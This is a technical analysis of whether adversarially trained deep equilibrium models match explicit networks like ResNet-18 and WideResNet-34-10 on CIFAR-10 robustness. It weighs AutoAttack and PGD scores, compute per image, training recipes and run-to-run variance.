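At equal parameter counts, the best adversarially trained DEQs have scored about as well as explicit networks under AutoAttack, but with lower clean accuracy. A DEQ uses its weights many times for each image, so it needs several times as much computation as an explicit network with the same number of parameters. At equal computation, the explicit networks do better.

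### Scores at equal parameter counts

In 2022, Yang and colleagues compared DEQ-Large with ResNet-18 and DEQ-XL with WideResNet-34-10, using PGD adversarial training for all four models. Both DEQs classify from the average of their states. In 2023, Yang and colleagues added a comparison under TRADES, where their best DEQ combined the random-state loss with input updates during inference. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A dash marks an unreported score.

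| Training method | Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (2022) | ResNet-18 | 10M | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| PGD (2022) | DEQ-Large | 10M | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| PGD (2022) | WideResNet-34-10 | 48M | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| PGD (2022) | DEQ-XL | 48M | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |
| TRADES (2023) | ResNet-18 | 10M | 81.47 | – | 49.14 |
| TRADES (2023) | Best DEQ-Large | 10M | 78.89 | 55.18 | 51.50 |

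For the 2022 models, the result depends on the attack. DEQ-Large trails ResNet-18 by 6.5 points under PGD but is level with it under AutoAttack. DEQ-XL trails WideResNet-34-10 by 4.9 points under PGD but leads it by 1.9 under AutoAttack. The fairest single measure is the lower of each model's two scores, and by that measure DEQ-Large trails by 1.4 points and DEQ-XL by 0.5.

Yang and colleagues described the DEQs in these results as competitive with the explicit networks or slightly more robust in 2022, but a year later they wrote that the robustness of general DEQs in the earlier paper still fell behind. The later assessment fits the lower scores better.

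DEQ-Large and DEQ-XL look better on a different measure, the share of correctly classified clean images that remain correct under attack. Using the lower scores, this share is 64% for DEQ-XL and 61% for WideResNet-34-10. But a model can raise this share by misclassifying difficult clean images, because it then has fewer correct predictions that an attack could easily change. A user would care about how many images the model classifies correctly with and without an attack, and WideResNet-34-10 does better on both.

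### Did AutoAttack work equally well on both kinds of model?

The explicit networks and the DEQs respond to AutoAttack very differently when the DEQs average their states:

| Model | Output used | PGD | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Final layer | 53.58 | 48.51 | −5.07 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Final layer | 56.60 | 52.19 | −4.41 |
| DEQ-Large | Final state | 42.67 | 37.27 | −5.40 |
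| DEQ-XL | Final state | 48.58 | 43.97 | −4.61 |
| DEQ-Large | Average of states | 47.12 | 48.37 | +1.25 |
| DEQ-XL | Average of states | 51.70 | 54.09 | +2.39 |

When a DEQ classifies from its final state, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by about five points more than PGD does, as it does for an explicit network. With state averaging, AutoAttack is weaker than PGD, probably because its gradients match the average poorly. If AutoAttack had lowered accuracy by its usual four or five points more than PGD, DEQ-XL would have scored about 47% and DEQ-Large about 42%, well below the explicit networks. Nobody has shown that a better attack would lower accuracy this much, but DEQ-XL's 1.9-point lead holds only if none would.

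DEQ-XL's early-state readout is another reason to distrust the AutoAttack column. Its lowest accuracy is 56.58% under AutoAttack but 48.88% under PGD, a simpler attack. Ranking by AutoAttack alone would make early-state readout the best choice for DEQ-XL and put it more than four points ahead of WideResNet-34-10.

Explicit networks clearly outperform DEQs that predict from their final state, as DEQs ordinarily do. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-18 is 11.2 points ahead of DEQ-Large, and WideResNet-34-10 is 8.2 points ahead of DEQ-XL. State averaging closes the gap, either by making the model more robust or by making it harder to attack with the available gradients.

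A similar question applies to the 2023 models, which classify from the second-to-last state. The one trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training had 47.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the comparable 2022 model had 37.27% at its final state. When the solver has nearly converged, neighbouring states should be almost identical and almost equally robust, so a ten-point difference needs an explanation. Yang and colleagues used a heavier Jacobian penalty, among other changes to the training, which may explain some of the difference. But the attack also cannot differentiate directly through the solver that produces the second-to-last state, whereas it can differentiate through the unrolled steps that produce the final state. Running AutoAttack on the final state of the 2023 models would show how much of the improvement was real.

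### The 2023 lead over ResNet-18

The best DEQ from 2023 beats ResNet-18 by 2.36 points under AutoAttack. It also gets input updates at inference, which ResNet-18 does not. The next table gives the accuracy of each version of DEQ-Large minus that of the ResNet-18 trained with the same method.

| Training method | Loss computed at | Input updates | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Last state | No | −4.63 | −0.93 |
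| PGD | Random state | No | −3.59 | −0.42 |
| PGD | Last state | Yes | −5.01 | +0.80 |
| PGD | Random state | Yes | −1.89 | −4.72 |
| TRADES | Last state | No | −6.55 | +1.19 |
| TRADES | Random state | No | −3.83 | +0.50 |
| TRADES | Last state | Yes | −7.67 | +1.38 |
| TRADES | Random state | Yes | −2.58 | +2.36 |

Without input updates, the DEQ scores slightly below ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training and slightly above it with TRADES. No gap in these four rows is larger than 1.2 points. Input updates account for most of the DEQ's largest lead, and it is unclear whether the attacks on the models that use them were strong enough. A like-for-like comparison would give ResNet-18 an input update too, since entropy minimization also works on explicit networks.

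All eight DEQs have lower clean accuracy than ResNet-18, so some of their robustness may come from a trade-off with clean accuracy. ResNet-18's two results give a rough estimate of that trade-off. Going from PGD adversarial training to TRADES, it loses 1.05 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.63 points under AutoAttack. If that ratio held at lower clean accuracy, a ResNet-18 with the best DEQ's clean accuracy of 78.89% would have about 50.7% under AutoAttack, and the DEQ's lead would shrink to 0.8 points. By the same estimate, the TRADES-trained DEQ without either addition would go from 1.2 points ahead to nearly 3 points behind.

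This calculation is crude because it extends a line through two points from different training methods, and the real trade-off probably gets worse as clean accuracy falls. A proper test would train both architectures with several values of TRADES's β and compare their robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. Until someone does this, a DEQ with higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy has not clearly beaten ResNet-18.

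The loss of clean accuracy seems specific to adversarial training. McCallum and colleagues list the original 10-million-parameter multiscale DEQ at 93.8% on CIFAR-10 with normal training, ahead of ResNet-18 at 92.9%. At the final state, DEQ-Large dropped 14.5 points, from 92.53% with normal training to 78.03% with PGD adversarial training. ResNet-18 dropped about 10.4 points, based on McCallum's figure for normal training and Yang's for adversarial training. Scores from different laboratories are not strictly comparable, but the DEQ seems to lose more clean accuracy under adversarial training.

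### Why equal parameters do not mean equal compute

Two models with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of compute, because one may use each weight more often. For example, an explicit network with ten fully connected layers of one million weights each uses every weight once per input, which takes ten million multiplications. A DEQ with all ten million weights in a single layer uses every weight once per solver iteration, so eight iterations take eighty million multiplications.

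One could instead match the explicit network's computation by giving the DEQ a layer of 1.25 million weights and running it eight times. The DEQ would then have an eighth of the parameters, which favours the explicit network, whereas matching parameters favours the DEQ by letting it use more computation. Which comparison is more useful depends on whether storage or processing time is scarce.

McCallum and colleagues argue that DEQs can do well for their size because they reuse weights. One sufficiently wide layer, applied N times, can represent any network of N layers, and running it for more than N steps adds effective depth without adding parameters. With normal training, their reversible DEQ with 5 million parameters reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as a ResNet-101 with 40 million. Extra iterations can therefore be valuable, but they still require compute.

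### Estimated operations per image

The two papers on DEQ robustness match models by parameter count and do not count operations, but the layer sizes allow an estimate. A convolution uses each weight once at every output position. A 3 × 3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 has 36,864 weights, so on a 32 × 32 grid it takes 36,864 × 1,024, or about 38 million, multiplications. ResNet-18 in its usual CIFAR-10 form has about 11 million weights and takes 0.56 billion multiplications across all its layers, so it uses each weight about 50 times on average.

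DEQ-Large has four resolutions with 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels. Each time the number of channels doubles, a convolution's weights quadruple, but the grid has a quarter as many positions, so every resolution does about the same amount of work. If the highest resolution is the full 32 × 32 and the weights follow this pattern, the average number of uses per weight is

$$\frac{1\cdot 1024 + 4\cdot 256 + 16\cdot 64 + 64\cdot 16}{1+4+16+64} \approx 48.$$

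With 10 million weights, the DEQ's layer takes about 0.48 billion multiplications per application, nearly as many as ResNet-18 takes to process the whole image. The DEQ applies the layer at least eight times if the solver runs to its cap.

| Model | Passes through the layer or network | Multiplications per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 0.56 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1 | 6.7 |
| DEQ-Large, 8 solver iterations | 8 | 3.9 |
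| DEQ-Large, 8 iterations and 5 unrolled steps | 13 | 6.3 |
| DEQ-Large with input updates | about 90 | 43 |
| DEQ-XL, 8 solver iterations | 8 | 19 |
| DEQ-XL, 8 iterations and 5 unrolled steps | 13 | 30 |

The row with input updates is based on 40 gradient steps, each with one forward and one backward pass through the layer, and both passes are counted as equal compute. The DEQ-XL rows are based on the assumption that DEQ-XL's weights follow the same pattern as DEQ-Large's. All the DEQ figures are rough. They slightly overcount because some of the weights belong to the classifier, which runs only once, but they also omit the arithmetic of Broyden's method, which would raise the total.

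DEQ-Large therefore does about seven times as much work as ResNet-18 after eight solver iterations, and about eleven times as much if it continues to the unrolled final state. The best 2023 model does nearly 80 times as much. The gap is smaller for DEQ-XL, which does roughly three to five times the work of WideResNet-34-10, because the WideResNet itself does a lot of computation. Parameter count is only a loose guide to computation even among explicit networks, since the WideResNet uses each weight about 144 times, compared with 50 in ResNet-18. It has only three resolutions and keeps more of its weights on large grids.

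Early-state readout is the exception, since a DEQ that stops at state 3 takes only about 1.4 billion multiplications. But with that readout, the 2022 DEQ-Large had 25.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, far below ResNet-18's accuracy.

### Comparing models with similar computation

By these estimates, WideResNet-34-10 is closer to DEQ-Large in computation than ResNet-18 is, and is the closest of the explicit networks. With PGD adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 has 86.07% clean accuracy and 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack. DEQ-Large with state averaging has 79.67% and 48.37%. The WideResNet therefore leads by 6.4 points on clean images and 3.8 points under AutoAttack. The second gap grows to 5.1 points if DEQ-Large's lower PGD score is used in place of its AutoAttack score.

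The best DEQ-Large from 2023 still has lower accuracy under AutoAttack (51.50%) than the WideResNet, and it needs about six times the computation. It used TRADES, the random-state loss and input updates, whereas the WideResNet used only ordinary PGD adversarial training.

WideResNet-34-10 has nearly five times as many parameters as DEQ-Large, so this comparison puts the DEQ at a disadvantage in size. At 32 bits each, DEQ-Large's parameters take about 40 megabytes and the WideResNet's about 190. That difference could matter on a small device, but the DEQ's extra computation would probably also be a problem there. The stronger argument for the DEQ is its training memory, which does not grow with the number of solver iterations. Neither of the two papers compares this memory use with that of an explicit network.

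The imbalance is similar in training. With ten-step PGD, ResNet-18 requires 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the whole network, while a DEQ-Large trained with unrolling requires 198 passes through its layer. If forward and backward passes take the same number of operations, the DEQ needs about eight times as much computation per image.

### What the timings show

Running time doesn't depend only on the number of operations, because a graphics processor also spends time moving data. McCallum and colleagues think that DEQs could eventually use graphics processors more efficiently than explicit networks, since backpropagation does not have to store and reload a long forward pass. This would save time only in training, because inference doesn't need backpropagation. They concede that their reversible DEQ can still be slower than a comparable explicit model and attribute this largely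 to the implementation.

The available timings are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues measured 94.9 images per second for DEQ-Large at inference without input updates, and 30.2 images per second for PGD adversarial training, which runs 11 forward solves and 11 gradients per image. Even if the forward solves took up all the training time, they would run at about 330 per second. That is more than three times the inference speed, which suggests that the inference measurement used smaller batches or included other work. Comparing either speed with published speeds for ResNet-18 would therefore be misleading.

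*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* reports that a forward pass at test time takes 63.9 milliseconds for the original multiscale DEQ and 13.3 milliseconds for its most constrained model, but it gives no time for an explicit network. It cites a figure of 2.5 to 3 times slower for DEQs than for explicit networks, which comes from earlier work with normal training and other baselines. The speed and memory use of an adversarially trained DEQ and an explicit network still need to be measured on the same hardware with the same batch size.

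### Differences in training

Yang and colleagues took the explicit networks' scores from two papers led by Tianyu Pang, a co-author of the two DEQ papers, instead of training those networks themselves. The scores for PGD adversarial training come from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021), and the TRADES score comes from a 2022 paper. The DEQs and explicit networks therefore differ in training recipe as well as architecture.

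According to Yang and colleagues, robust explicit networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay, and training stops soon after the learning rate first drops. They trained their DEQs with Adam, a smoothly falling learning rate and no weight decay for 210 epochs, including about 31 of pretraining. The DEQ settings largely follow earlier work on normal training, while the explicit settings come from research on adversarial training.

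Weight decay is probably the most important difference, because Yang and colleagues describe the explicit recipe's techniques as crucial to adversarial training, but weight decay made their DEQ training break down. The breakdown could be a reason to expect better results once someone finds a stable recipe. It is also a practical disadvantage of the architecture, since DEQs cannot currently use a method that helps explicit networks.

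Early stopping probably matters less. Adversarially trained networks often overfit, so their robust accuracy on new images falls late in training. Yang and colleagues saw this happen sooner with PGD adversarial training than with TRADES, but they chose checkpoints by validation accuracy under PGD, which has much the same effect as stopping early.

Training ResNet-18 with the DEQ recipe, which uses Adam and no weight decay, would help to separate the two possible causes of its gap with DEQ-Large. If ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 82.5% to around 79%, the recipe would explain the gap. If its accuracy did not change, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

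### How large a difference could be chance?

None of the DEQ scores has error bars, but repeated runs of an explicit network give some idea of the uncertainty. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, trained with ten-step PGD had 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three random seeds.

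If DEQs vary by the same amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, and gaps below 1.5 points could easily be chance. Such gaps include the 0.14 points between DEQ-Large and ResNet-18 and the ordinary TRADES-trained DEQ's 1.19-point lead. DEQ-XL's 1.9-point lead and the best 2023 model's 2.36-point lead are larger, but both have more serious problems than chance. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, and DEQs may vary more because their training easily becomes unstable.

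The PreActResNet-18's average score is 1.56 points below the ResNet-18 score that Yang and colleagues used, although the two networks have nearly the same architecture and both were trained with PGD. Compared with the PreActResNet-18, the 2022 DEQ-Large would have appeared to lead by 1.4 points under AutoAttack instead of trailing by 0.14.

### Stronger explicit networks

ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 are reasonable baselines for a controlled comparison, but they are far from the strongest robust classifiers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the ranks of four explicit models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robustness under AutoAttack. The parameter counts below are derived from the architectures.

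| CIFAR-10 rank | Architecture | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366M |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267M |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 37M |
| 43 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267M |

The top model has nearly eight times as many parameters as DEQ-XL, so size probably helps. But training must also account for much of the difference in ranking. Two models with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture are 38 places apart, and a network with 37 million parameters, fewer than DEQ-XL, is in the top ten.

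Some leaderboard models train on additional real or generated images, while Yang and colleagues used only CIFAR-10's own training set. A fair comparison with the ninth-ranked model would train a DEQ of similar size on the same images with the same method. Without that experiment, that model's rank shows what an explicit network of DEQ-XL's size can achieve, but not how much of the gap comes from the architecture.

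Small differences in evaluation also matter when the gaps between models are this small. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* saves computation by using a quarter of the test images and only three of AutoAttack's attacks. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard, which is more than three times the gap between DEQ-Large and ResNet-18.

### Replication and larger datasets

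The closest thing to a replication of the 2022 result is a baseline in the 2023 paper, for which Yang and colleagues again trained DEQ-Large with ordinary PGD adversarial training. Its lowest score was 47.58%, compared with 47.12% in 2022. The agreement is encouraging, but both papers have the same lead author, and the two numbers do not measure the same thing because the training, readout and attacks all changed.

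The survey of DEQ robustness in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* lists no independent replication of these experiments, and its most recent entries date from 2024. One of them is LyaDEQ, whose adversarially trained versions used a different architecture and were tested against weaker attacks. An unpublished or overlooked replication may exist, but so far the matched comparison comes from one line of work.

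The comparison also rests on one dataset. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had not tested adversarially trained DEQs on ImageNet because they lacked time, and suggested using a faster form of adversarial training there. The 2023 paper also left larger benchmarks to future work. Computing time is a considerable obstacle. At the 30.2 images per second they measured on CIFAR-10, a single pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 12 hours on one graphics processor, even if the images were only 32 × 32. At the usual 224 × 224, each image has 49 times as many pixels.
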